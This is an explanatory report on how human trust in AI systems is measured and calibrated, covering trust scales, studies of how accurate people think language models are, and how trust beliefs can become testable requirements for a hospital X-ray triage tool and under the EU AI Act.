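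With alarms, the correlation between trust and reliance can be positive or negative depending on which behaviour researchers count. In a study of 98 people by Huegli and colleagues, included in Patton's review, the correlations between trust and agreeing with the system's alerts were −0.22 and −0.03. Those between trust and accepting its silence as a sign that all was well were 0.20 and 0.13, a difference that would have been lost in a single measure of reliance.

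Patton suggests that checking may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because people who trusted automation more looked at it less (an average correlation of −0.31). But that average comes from only three correlations, in two studies with 41 people in total. In another study, where people had to request extra information, those with more trust requested it more often (a correlation of 0.35). The results may differ because people look at a screen out of suspicion but request more information out of interest.

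Records of real conversations are also limited because they show what users say next but little about what users believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). For example, someone who reads a chatbot's medical advice, says thank you and then phones a doctor will look like a trusting user in these records.

A study that needs to explain behaviour should therefore measure trust and reliance separately, and also record people's workload, self-confidence and freedom to refuse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* notes that a person may reject an AI's recommendation because the AI is pursuing a different goal, even if they think it is good at what it does. None of the measures above solves this problem.

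### What people mean by "AI"

Public surveys often ask about trust in AI as a whole. The 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international opinion survey, found that 87 per cent of the public in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it is hard to say what the Chinese public trusts more, because one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot, another of the company that runs it, and another of the government that regulates it. People in the two countries also use different products and may use the word "trust" differently. HCTS scores were also hard to compare, even when everyone rated the same use of facial recognition.

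General trust in AI is also a weak predictor of how people will judge a particular piece of advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, general trust predicted trust in the advice with a coefficient of 0.20 and intention to rely on it with a coefficient of 0.23. Both coefficients fell to about 0.05 once the analysis included people's judgements of the advice, such as its quality and safety.

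A more useful survey question would specify who is being trusted, with what, and what could go wrong. For example, a survey could ask people whether they would let their bank's AI assistant move £500 between their accounts without asking first. It could then ask separately whether they expect the assistant to choose the right account and the bank to refund them if the assistant chooses the wrong one.

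## How much trust is the right amount

A trust score alone cannot show whether people should trust a system more or less. Someone who trusts a faulty system too much can give the same rating as someone who trusts an excellent one too little. Researchers also need to know how well the system works.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust, also known as undertrust.

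Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a hospital tries three X-ray tools that find 60, 75 and 90 per cent of urgent cases, and a radiologist expects them to find 74, 75 and 76 per cent. Her expectations are right on average, but their resolution is poor because they barely differ between tools that perform very differently.

Specificity is how closely trust follows particular parts of a system or particular moments. If a tool reads chest images well but wrist images badly, a radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity will trust it only with the chest images. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it will fall when a new scanner starts producing images that the tool reads badly. If her trust has low temporal specificity, it will follow only long-term changes.

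Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means rejecting automation that could have helped. Both terms describe behaviour rather than trust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, warn that misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See expect overtrust to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but these behaviours can have other causes, such as a hospital rule requiring radiologists to use a tool.

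### Right on average, wrong case by case

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong AI output and underreliance as rejecting right output. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its user accepts 80 answers and rejects 20, but cannot tell the good ones from the bad. On average, the result will look like this:

| | AI is right (80) | AI is wrong (20) |
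|---|---|---|
| User accepts (80) | 64: appropriate reliance | 16: overreliance |
| User rejects (20) | 16: underreliance | 4: appropriate rejection |

A user who chooses at random accepts 80 answers, as many as the AI gets right, but ends up with 32 wrong answers. Someone who accepted everything would have only 20. A user who could recognise every mistake would also accept 80 answers, but would have none wrong. The acceptance rate therefore can't be used to tell the best user from one who chooses at random.

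According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Other researchers ask people how much they trust a system in general. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects that a general rating cannot measure calibration, because calibration is a relation between trust and the system's capability.

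People's beliefs about a system can also fit its actual reliability better or worse than their behaviour does. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, which found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke. Telling people about an expert system helped them calibrate their confidence in its reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. However, in a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, people who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not.

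### Ranges for the HCTS

*How Much Trust is Enough?* proposes ranges for interpreting scores on the HCTS, which run from 1 to 5. A score of 2.30 or less indicates undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 is adequate, and 3.61 or more indicates overtrust.

The method comes from research on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that rates how easy a product is to use from 0 to 100. To interpret the scores, researchers had people fill in the questionnaire and also describe the product with a phrase such as "poor" or "excellent". Two HCTS studies took a similar approach, one of 711 people on police use of facial recognition and one of 227 on paying by facial recognition. Participants watched a short video, filled in the HCTS, and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

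The researchers then compared the average HCTS scores of people who had chosen different descriptions. They merged neighbouring groups that did not differ significantly in both studies, where this made sense. After two rounds, four groups remained.

| Description of trust | Average score, police study (people) | Average score, payment study (people) |
|---|---|---|
| I completely do not trust it | 1.98 (50) | 2.28 (21) |
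| I am not sure if I trust it | 2.79 (187) | 2.81 (61) |
| I trust it moderately | 3.12 (281) | 3.11 (73) |
| I trust it completely | 3.68 (181) | 3.67 (62) |

The three descriptions that disappeared are "I mostly trust it", "I somewhat do not trust it" and "I mostly do not trust it". People who chose them are now counted under a neighbouring description. Losing "I mostly trust it" matters most, because the researchers regard trusting a system moderately or mostly as about right, and trusting it completely as a possible sign of overtrust. If the top group includes people who mostly trusted the system, the ranges mark them as possibly overtrusting even though the researchers consider their level of trust about right.

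Next, the researchers calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval around each group's average, which shows how precisely they had estimated it. They placed a cut-off in the middle of each gap between neighbouring intervals. Across both studies, the cut-offs were 2.51, 2.96 and 3.38.

The right amount of trust depends on the situation, so the researchers wanted a broad middle range and did not use these cut-offs for the final ranges. They started "adequate" at the top of the lowest group's interval (2.28, rounded to 2.30) and ended it at the bottom of the highest group's interval (3.60).

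The two studies agree closely. Even the most trusting group averaged less than 3.7 out of 5, so a design team should not mistake a score of 3.7 for a lukewarm result.

But the ranges cannot show whether anyone's trust was right. Participants judged systems they had only seen in a video. The researchers did not measure how well any system worked, and assumed that complete trust is too much and a complete lack of trust is too little. Someone who answers "agree" to every favourable statement and "disagree" to both statements about risk scores 4.0, which counts as overtrust even if the system is excellent and well regulated. Neutral answers to every statement count as "adequate" trust, even if the system is wrong half the time.

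High trust need not be careless either. Lee and See cite findings that people with a high propensity to trust others are no more gullible than people with a low propensity, and are better at predicting who is trustworthy. In a 1993 experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. The HCTS researchers describe their scale as a measure of propensity, so these findings are a reason not to treat a high score as a fault.

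The confidence intervals cause a separate problem. They show how precisely a study has estimated a group's average, not how widely the people in the group differ. In the police study, the standard error for the top group was 0.04, from which one can work out the spread of individual scores:

standard deviation = standard error × √(number of people) = 0.04 × √181 ≈ 0.54

If the scores are normally distributed, about 44 per cent of the top group scored 3.60 or less and would count as having adequate trust. About 30 per cent of the group with no trust at all would also count as having adequate trust, and about a sixth of those who trusted the system moderately would count as overtrusting it.

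A larger sample would also move the boundaries, even if nobody's trust changed. With ten times as many participants, the intervals would be about a third as wide, and the top of the lowest group's interval would fall from 2.28 to about 2.17. A person with a score of 2.22 would then be classified as having adequate trust instead of undertrust. At the other end, a single point on one of the nine statements separates the highest adequate score (3.56) from the lowest overtrust score (3.67).

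The researchers caution that the ranges are not normative, that setting them involved a good deal of subjectivity, and that two similar technologies cannot represent all others. They want further studies to check whether the "adequate" range reflects appropriate trust. They also wonder whether scores near 3, the middle of the scale, show moderate trust or a reluctance to take a position.

A team can use the ranges to compare its users with the people in these studies. The team needs to know how well the system works to decide whether its users trust it too much.

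### How people judge a system

Users rarely have that information. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trustworthiness Assessment Model of how people form an opinion without it. In the model, people rely on pieces of evidence called cues, such as a published accuracy figure, a strange answer, a company's logo or a colleague's recommendation. The idea comes from research on how people judge one another, for example by inferring that someone who is talkative and wears colourful clothes is an extravert.

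For the judgement to be accurate, the cues must be relevant and available, and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. Suppose a radiologist wants to know whether an X-ray tool is good at finding broken wrists. Test results for wrist images are highly relevant, much more so than the manufacturer's fame. But the manufacturer may publish only one accuracy figure for all parts of the body, which makes the wrist results unavailable. Even if they are available, she may not notice them if the link to them in the manual is faint.

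Even if she finds the results, she may give them too little weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences influence laypeople more than large-scale tests do. One missed fracture, especially in her first week, could therefore affect her opinion more than a test on thousands of images.

A person can also use every cue well and still be wrong. If the tool performs badly on images from a new scanner and nothing reveals this, the radiologist will trust it too much through no fault of her own. Schlicker and colleagues call such a judgement justified but not accurate. Publishing the tool's results for the new scanner would help, but training her to be more careful would not.

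Some researchers are wary of the term "calibrated trust", which is used in different ways. It can mean a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness, a match between trust and a property such as accuracy, or accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Matching trust to accuracy is hard to make sense of. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, it is unclear how much of it would equal an accuracy of 90 per cent.

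Many cues about whether to trust a system come from other people, such as a developer's test figures, a certifier's label or a colleague's recommendation. These cues save time, but they reflect the standards and mistakes of whoever produced them. Some are deliberately false, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

The model is a theoretical proposal, and it does not predict how much weight people will give each cue. It also defines "actual trustworthiness" unusually, as how well a system meets a particular person's standards. People can therefore make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. This result is reasonable when someone stops expecting software never to make mistakes, but less so when someone has merely given up on privacy.

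### What people think language models know

Researchers can measure a system's accuracy and compare it with how accurate people believe it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people in the United States read language models' answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions were a mix of difficult multiple-choice exam questions and trivia.

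The researchers used two measures. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the estimates into bands, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × |average estimate − accuracy|)

Suppose someone gives half the answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 60 per cent of those are right. They give the other half a 50 per cent chance, and 40 per cent are right. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated chance and the share of answers that are right, which is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

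Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A person who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. Discrimination is close to Lee and See's idea of resolution, applied to single answers.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Users do not normally see these probabilities.

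| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
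| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on exam questions and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trivia results show that these are separate problems. On trivia questions, people's overall confidence was roughly right, with a calibration error almost as low as the model's, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than on the exam questions.

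The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimation. The researchers wanted the models' confidence to vary evenly from low to high, so they included an unusually large number of hard questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment. Participants who knew from experience that such models are usually right would therefore have seemed overconfident. This does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

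People also relied on the length of the explanation, which was a bad cue. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only an answer and a statement of confidence.

Both measures improved when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers picked out the existing estimates in which the wording happened to match, rather than testing new participants, and they tuned the matching rule on the same data. The gains in the table are therefore probably somewhat too large.

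Knowing when to doubt the models did not help people answer the exam questions. Participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer. In practice, a well-founded doubt is useful only if the user can look something up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

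The three models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. This makes good calibration easier to achieve but less informative. If a model is right 97 times out of 100, someone who gives every answer a 97 per cent chance has no calibration error but will accept all three wrong answers. Newer models' stated confidence is an imperfect guide because it still exceeds their accuracy on average, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models.

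Less is known about agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users perceive agents' reliability accurately, and recommends following users over time. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking, although trust was the lowest-rated quality overall. Whether these 22 people trusted the system too much depends on how often its summaries are wrong, which they could hardly have learned from a brief trial.

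### When users cannot check

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can often look facts up, while users of many decision-support systems cannot check the advice when they have to decide. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Even an experienced and careful officer therefore cannot tell how often the system is wrong, so someone else has to measure it.

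Even an exact error rate does not settle how much to rely on a system. If *p* is the probability that the system is right, and checking would catch any mistake, then checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an X-ray tool is right 98 per cent of the time, and checking an image costs £5 in radiologist time. Checking is then worthwhile if a mistake costs more than £250. The patient's loss from a missed tumour is far greater than that, but a hospital that counts only its own expenses might decide that checking isn't worthwhile. How much to rely on the tool therefore depends on whose losses count, as well as on evidence of how often it is wrong.

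The right level of trust also varies between users and between the people a system affects. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a diagnostic system that is right 85 per cent of the time may be good enough for a novice, while an expert would need 95 per cent to find it useful. In another, a program for detecting skin cancer is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, so it meets a standard of 90 per cent only for the patient with light skin. If a clinic told both patients only the average accuracy, the patient with light skin would expect too little of the program and the patient with dark skin too much.

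Organisations that choose or certify systems for users have their own standards. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that managers may call a system trustworthy if they expect it to raise profits or cut costs. Certifiers apply the rules of their region, so a system could pass in the United States and fail in the European Union. Someone who sees a "trustworthy AI" label may wrongly assume that the certifier checked the things they care about. A more useful label would list what the certifier tested, on which groups of people, and how many errors it would accept.

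Having a person approve each output does not solve the problem by itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, reports that almost all of them have a scientist approve the work. But it warns that a record of approvals and rejections is no evidence that the scientist could tell good work from bad. A reviewer who approves 95 results out of 100 may have found the five bad ones or rejected five at random.

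A laboratory could test how well a reviewer checks an AI agent's work by mixing in some results it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches hardly any, the approved work is about as reliable as the agent's unreviewed work, and the laboratory should give the agent's error rate to the people who will depend on the results.

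## Turning trust models into requirements for an AI system

In engineering, a requirement is a condition that a finished system either meets or fails. For example, a laboratory that tests its reviewers with planted errors has to decide how many they must catch. Trust models list beliefs, such as "the tool is competent", rather than requirements. A team can't build a belief into software, so it has to work out what would make the belief true, how users could find out whether it is true, and how to check both. The result is a trust requirement, a checkable condition on the system, its interface or its setting that helps users trust the system to the right degree.

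### What the research offers a designer

A team might start with studies of what influences trust in AI. In *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) searched two databases for research published between 2011 and May 2021. They kept 23 studies, on systems ranging from voice assistants to surgical robots, and sorted the influences on trust into three themes.

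| Theme | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical conditions | 8 | Data protection, technical support, clear responsibility for harm |
| Technical and design features | 12 | Correct predictions, explanations, a smiling virtual agent, a lower voice |
| User characteristics | 16 | Personality, education, past experience, opinions of the system's credibility and risk |

Bach and colleagues count 22 studies under the theme of user characteristics and conclude that this theme dominates. But their results table lists only 16 different studies under it, so the 22 apparently includes some studies more than once.

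The theme also includes much that is not really about the user. The largest group, with ten studies, covers attitudes, including how honest, risky or well-meaning people think a system is. These are the beliefs in the HCTM, and they can change when the system changes. Only three studies concern lasting traits such as personality and gender.

Bach and colleagues repeat a suggestion that interfaces should identify users' personality traits and tell users what those traits are. The suggestion comes from one study, in which practical, conventional people trusted the system most. A hospital would probably learn more by asking its radiologists what mistakes they have seen the tool make.

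Only seven of the 23 studies define trust. Four use Mayer and colleagues' definition, two use Lee and See's, and one has its own. Eight more discuss the concept without defining it, and the other eight do neither. Of the 16 studies that used a survey, 12 used only questions the researchers had written themselves. So when a study reports that a feature "increased trust", it is often unclear what it measured. One study found that people who had to use a system had no choice but to trust it, which describes reliance rather than trust.

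Bach and colleagues recommend choosing a definition of trust to suit the setting. They suggest Mayer and colleagues' definition where a system's output could seriously affect the user, as in health or personal finance, and Lee and See's where the output matters less, as with information systems at work. An X-ray tool is hard to classify this way because it is an information system used at work, but its mistakes affect the patient's health rather than the user's.

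The list of technical features is a poor specification because it mixes correct predictions with smiles, security logos and a lower voice. Each of these was associated with more trust in at least one study, but a smile does not make a system more trustworthy. A team that implemented the whole list could build a system that people trust more than they should.

### From a belief to a condition

*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) points designers to ISO 9241-210, an international standard for human-centred design. Under this standard, a team studies the users and their setting, writes requirements, designs something, tests it with users, and repeats the steps as needed. The team can use these steps to decide when to ask about trust, but the standard doesn't specify which questions to ask.

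In 2023 Sousa and colleagues proposed a human-centred trustworthy framework to fill this gap. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* describes it as an adaptation of the HCTM that adds Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity. Adding integrity is useful because the HCTS leaves out honesty. But a list of beliefs doesn't specify how good the system has to be, so the team still has to decide that.

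Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put numbers on that decision. They wrote the paper as a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It starts from nine characteristics of an AI system. For each one, the user judges how much it matters in the setting, which Stanton and Jensen call its pertinence. Dividing the importance rating by the total of all nine ratings gives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The formula then divides each characteristic's measured value by the risk of the setting, from 1 to 10:

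perceived technical trustworthiness = sum over the nine characteristics of (weight × measured value ÷ risk)

Stanton and Jensen calculate trust as the product of this sum, a score for the user's experience of the interface, and a score for the user's general readiness to trust AI. They illustrate the formula with two invented cases: a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10, and a student getting music suggestions, where the risk is 2.

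| Characteristic | Importance to doctor (1–10) | Diagnostic system | Importance to student (1–10) | Music system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
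| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Stanton and Jensen calculate only accuracy's contribution in each case. Completing the sums gives 0.074 for the diagnostic system and 0.288 for the music system. The diagnostic system is at least as good on all nine characteristics, yet its score is about a quarter of the music system's.

Some of this is deliberate, because 90 per cent accuracy is less adequate for diagnoses than for songs. But dividing by risk goes too far. At a risk of 10, even a perfect system scores only 0.1, and a music system could score higher with a weighted average of 21 per cent, so no single pass mark could work for both.

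A worse problem is that adding the characteristics together lets good scores on some almost hide a failure on another. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible importance, and the diagnostic system scores zero for it because nobody answers for a wrong diagnosis. Yet raising that zero to 100 per cent would lift the total only from 0.074 to 0.089. A specification therefore needs a separate minimum for every characteristic that matters.

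Stanton and Jensen call their equation illustrative and list open questions, including how to rate risk. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023. It is still useful to a design team because it separates how much a characteristic matters in a given setting from whether its measured value is good enough for that setting.

Requirements engineers also have their own notations for trust. Secure Tropos, a modelling language from the early 2000s, represents a system as a network of people, organisations and software that depend on one another. An analyst draws who gives each task or permission to whom, and whether the giver trusts the receiver with it. Suppose a hospital gives the maker of its X-ray tool access to images for maintenance. If the hospital trusts the maker to fix faults but not to protect patients' privacy, the diagram shows a permission without matching trust. The analyst then has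 to add a safeguard, such as removing patients' names.

Amaral, Guizzardi and colleagues have developed a trust ontology, a formal vocabulary for the components of trust. It breaks trust down into a goal, beliefs about whether the other party can and will do what the goal requires, and beliefs about what could go wrong. The analyst uses each belief to look for a requirement.

Researchers have used Secure Tropos to examine how a university complied with Italian data protection law, and the ontology to analyse Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment service. These cases show that the notations can describe a real organisation, but they are not evidence that the resulting requirements made anyone's trust more accurate.

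### A specification for an X-ray triage tool

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day, of which 50 are urgent. A tool moves the X-rays it classifies as urgent to the front of the queue, and radiologists eventually read every X-ray. The radiologist who scored 2.89 on the HCTS rated the tool high on competence and low on structural assurance, so the team can start its interviews with structural assurance. The specification below covers the four HCTM beliefs one at a time. Its figures are invented, and a real hospital would set them with its clinicians.

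| Belief | User's concern | Requirement | Feature | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Does it find the urgent cases in the images I read? | The tool finds at least 90% of urgent images in each body region, and radiologists know how often it misses them | Results for each region, shown beside the queue | The 95% confidence interval for each region lies entirely above 90%; at least 18 of 20 radiologists estimate each miss rate to within five percentage points |
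| Perceived risk | What happens to an urgent case it misses? | No image waits more than four hours, whatever the tool decides | A timer that moves waiting images to the front | In a month's trial, radiologists open 99.5% of images within four hours and all of them within five |
| Benevolence | Does it put anyone ahead of my patients for the wrong reasons? | Only medical urgency and waiting time affect the order | A published list of everything that affects the order, and no access to billing data | Changing only the payment details leaves the order the same for all 500 test images |
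| Structural assurance | Who answers for a miss? | A contract says who is responsible for each kind of failure, and staff can trace every decision | A button that reports a miss and saves the image, the urgency score and the software version | Staff can reconstruct all of 50 randomly chosen decisions; at least 18 of 20 radiologists know whom to contact |

The competence row has separate tests for the tool and for the radiologists' beliefs about its competence. If the tool passes and the radiologists fail, the hospital should improve the display or the training. If the radiologists pass and the tool fails, they are right that the tool isn't competent enough, and the hospital should not use it.

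Testing the tool takes many images. If it finds 282 of 300 urgent wrist fractures, or 94 per cent, the confidence interval starts at about 91 per cent and the tool passes. If it finds 47 of 50, also 94 per cent, the interval starts below 88 per cent and the tool fails. A hospital that sees five urgent wrist images a day would need two months to collect 300.

The test of radiologists' beliefs has to specify what "error rate" means. A tool that marked nothing as urgent would have an overall error rate of only 5 per cent, even though it would miss all 50 urgent images in every 1,000. A better question is, "Out of 100 urgent wrist images, how many would the tool fail to mark?" The test also has to apply to each radiologist separately. If the true figure is 12 and two radiologists answer 2 and 22, both are badly wrong even though their average is correct.

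Five points is a wide margin for a good tool. Suppose the tool misses 2 per cent of urgent chest images and 6 per cent of urgent wrist images. A radiologist who thinks it never misses an urgent chest image is within five points and passes. A radiologist who answers 4 per cent for both regions also passes, but has no reason to look harder at wrists. The hospital could also ask which region the tool handles worse, and not accept zero as an estimate of the miss rate.

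The requirement for perceived risk concerns the danger itself rather than radiologists' opinion of it. If the tool misses 6 per cent of the 50 urgent images, three patients a day will join the ordinary queue. The timer limits how long they wait, but meeting the requirement also depends on having enough radiologists. If images arrive faster than radiologists can read them, old routine images will fill the front of the queue and delay new emergencies.

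The benevolence row replaces goodwill with something closer to a contract about what the tool will do. *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022), a comment on the NIST draft by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes a system as loyal to a person if its goals satisfy that person's objectives, and as disloyal if it claims to serve one person while putting others first. A system can also be partly loyal, and the institute wants the extent of that loyalty to be clear. The hospital may have legitimate aims besides medical urgency, such as meeting a waiting-time target for one department. If such a target affects the order, the published list should include it.

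A tool that passes the payment test on 500 images could still sometimes be influenced by payment details. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which here is 0.6 per cent, or six patients a day. Denying the tool access to billing data is therefore a stronger guarantee than the test, which mainly checks that the tool has no remaining access to that data.

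For structural assurance, one study in Bach and colleagues' review suggests that the manufacturer of a surgical robot should answer for manufacturing defects, the operator for how people use it, and whoever maintains it for maintenance faults. It also warns that the manufacturer may no longer exist, or that nobody may be able to establish the cause of the harm. The contract for the X-ray tool should therefore specify who compensates a patient in those cases.

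Protection of this kind may not improve radiologists' opinion of the tool. Stanton and Jensen cite the legal scholars Hill and O'Hara, who argue that rules can even create distrust, because people infer that the other party would behave badly without them. The protection is still worth including because its purpose is to protect staff and patients, so whether trust goes up is not a good measure of its success.

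### Why a trust score makes a bad target

A team can meet a requirement such as "Users shall score at least 4 on trust" without changing how well the system works. A project manager might still choose it because it takes less work to write and anyone can check it with a questionnaire.

Persuasion is the easiest way to meet a trust target. In one experiment that Bach and colleagues review, an animated interviewer asked people 16 questions like those at airport security, and people rated their trust in it after every four questions. A lower voice raised their trust. Trust also rose after each block of questions, whatever its starting level, although being asked questions reveals little about how well an interviewer detects threats. A team with a trust target of 4 could meet it by lowering the voice and surveying people a little later.

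A tool can also reach a required average trust rating because the users who rate it lowest stop using it. Suppose 15 of 20 radiologists give the tool an average of 4.2 and the other five give it 2.4. The overall mean is 3.75, and the tool fails. If those five stop using it and are left out of the next survey, the mean rises to 4.2 and the tool passes, even though they may have been the ones who had noticed its mistakes.

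A target of 4 may also be too high. *How Much Trust is Enough?* tentatively treats HCTS scores of 3.61 and above as a sign of overtrust. Those ranges have problems of their own, but a team that accepts them and sets a target of 4 would be requiring overtrust.

Some distrust may be worth keeping. Stanton and Jensen describe experiments in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6, guess the rule behind them, and test the guess by proposing other sequences. Most people guess "add two" and propose only sequences that fit, so they never learn that any rising sequence follows the rule. People who were distrustful by disposition, or whom the researchers had made distrustful, more often tried sequences that would break their own rule. The experiments concerned distrust of people, not software. Still, a radiologist who rechecks images the tool has left unmarked is doing much the same thing, and a team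 trying to raise its trust score would have a reason to discourage her.

The manager can fairly reply that a system may meet all its technical requirements and still not win widespread use, as Stanton and Jensen point out. If radiologists ignore an excellent tool, patients wait longer. Trust scores can reveal this problem when tests of the tool alone would not. The radiologist's score of 2.0 for structural assurance led the team to ask about liability, which an accuracy test would never have prompted them to do. A sudden drop in trust scores after an update may also be the earliest sign that something has gone wrong.

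All of this supports collecting the scores, but not setting a pass mark. The specification could require the team to interview at least five users and report the cause within a month if the average for any of the four beliefs falls by half a point between surveys. This requirement applies to the team's behaviour, which can be checked, and flattering users does not help to meet it.

A requirement can also include a trust score if the test compares different versions of the system. The hospital could have radiologists work through two practice queues in random order, one with the real tool and one with a deliberately worsened version, and give them feedback on the results. It would then require them to rate the worse version's competence at least half a point lower. A soothing voice would not help the tool pass, since it would raise both ratings. This is a practical test of warranted trust,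 which should change with what the system can do. The worsened version has to be realistic, because almost any interface would pass if the worsened version marked images at random.

### Standards and the AI Act

International standards also separate what users believe from what a system does. The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, a standard on software quality, defines trust as the degree to which someone "has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended". This definition leaves out vulnerability, so it is closer to perceived trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 24028, a 2020 technical report on AI, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

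Stanton and Jensen quote two other definitions of trustworthiness. A 2005 IEEE standard ties it to whether people can justifiably rely on the service a computer system delivers, and a 2019 joint standard defines it as an item's "ability to perform as and when required". Under the 2019 definition, the X-ray tool could be trustworthy even if its results were secret. The word "verifiable" in ISO/IEC 24028 rules out both this and meeting expectations merely by reassuring people. But the ISO/IEC 24028 definition depends on what stakeholders expect, and radiologists and managers may expect different things, so the specification has to identify whose expectations count.

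The European Union's AI Act, unlike these definitions, is legally binding, and its Article 14 deals most directly with trust. The version adopted in 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

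The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The 2024 text puts medical devices in Annex I, so the X-ray tool would probably fall under the later date. But Annex III lists systems for emergency patient triage, so a tool that also decided which emergency patients doctors see first might have to comply sooner.

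Missing standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. For now, a hospital or manufacturer has to decide for itself what effective oversight means.

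A company could easily interpret the clause on over-reliance too weakly. The clause requires that people be able to stay aware of the danger, and a warning on the login screen arguably achieves that. But radiologists who have read the warning may still skim past an image because the tool left it unmarked, so a better requirement would measure their behavior.

The hospital could build a practice queue of 300 old images, including 30 urgent ones that the tool is known to have missed. Twenty radiologists would read it with the tool's marks, and another 20 without them. If the group without marks recognises 90 per cent of the 30 urgent images, the specification could require the group with marks to recognise at least 85 per cent. A larger gap would mean that the absence of a mark is leading radiologists to overlook urgent images they would otherwise have recognised. The test should use old images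 because nobody should deliberately introduce delays into a queue of real patients.

### Making agents report what went wrong

Someone who gives an AI agent a long task often sees only the agent's report, whereas a radiologist using an AI system can look at the images herself. A specification for an agent therefore has to cover what the report contains.

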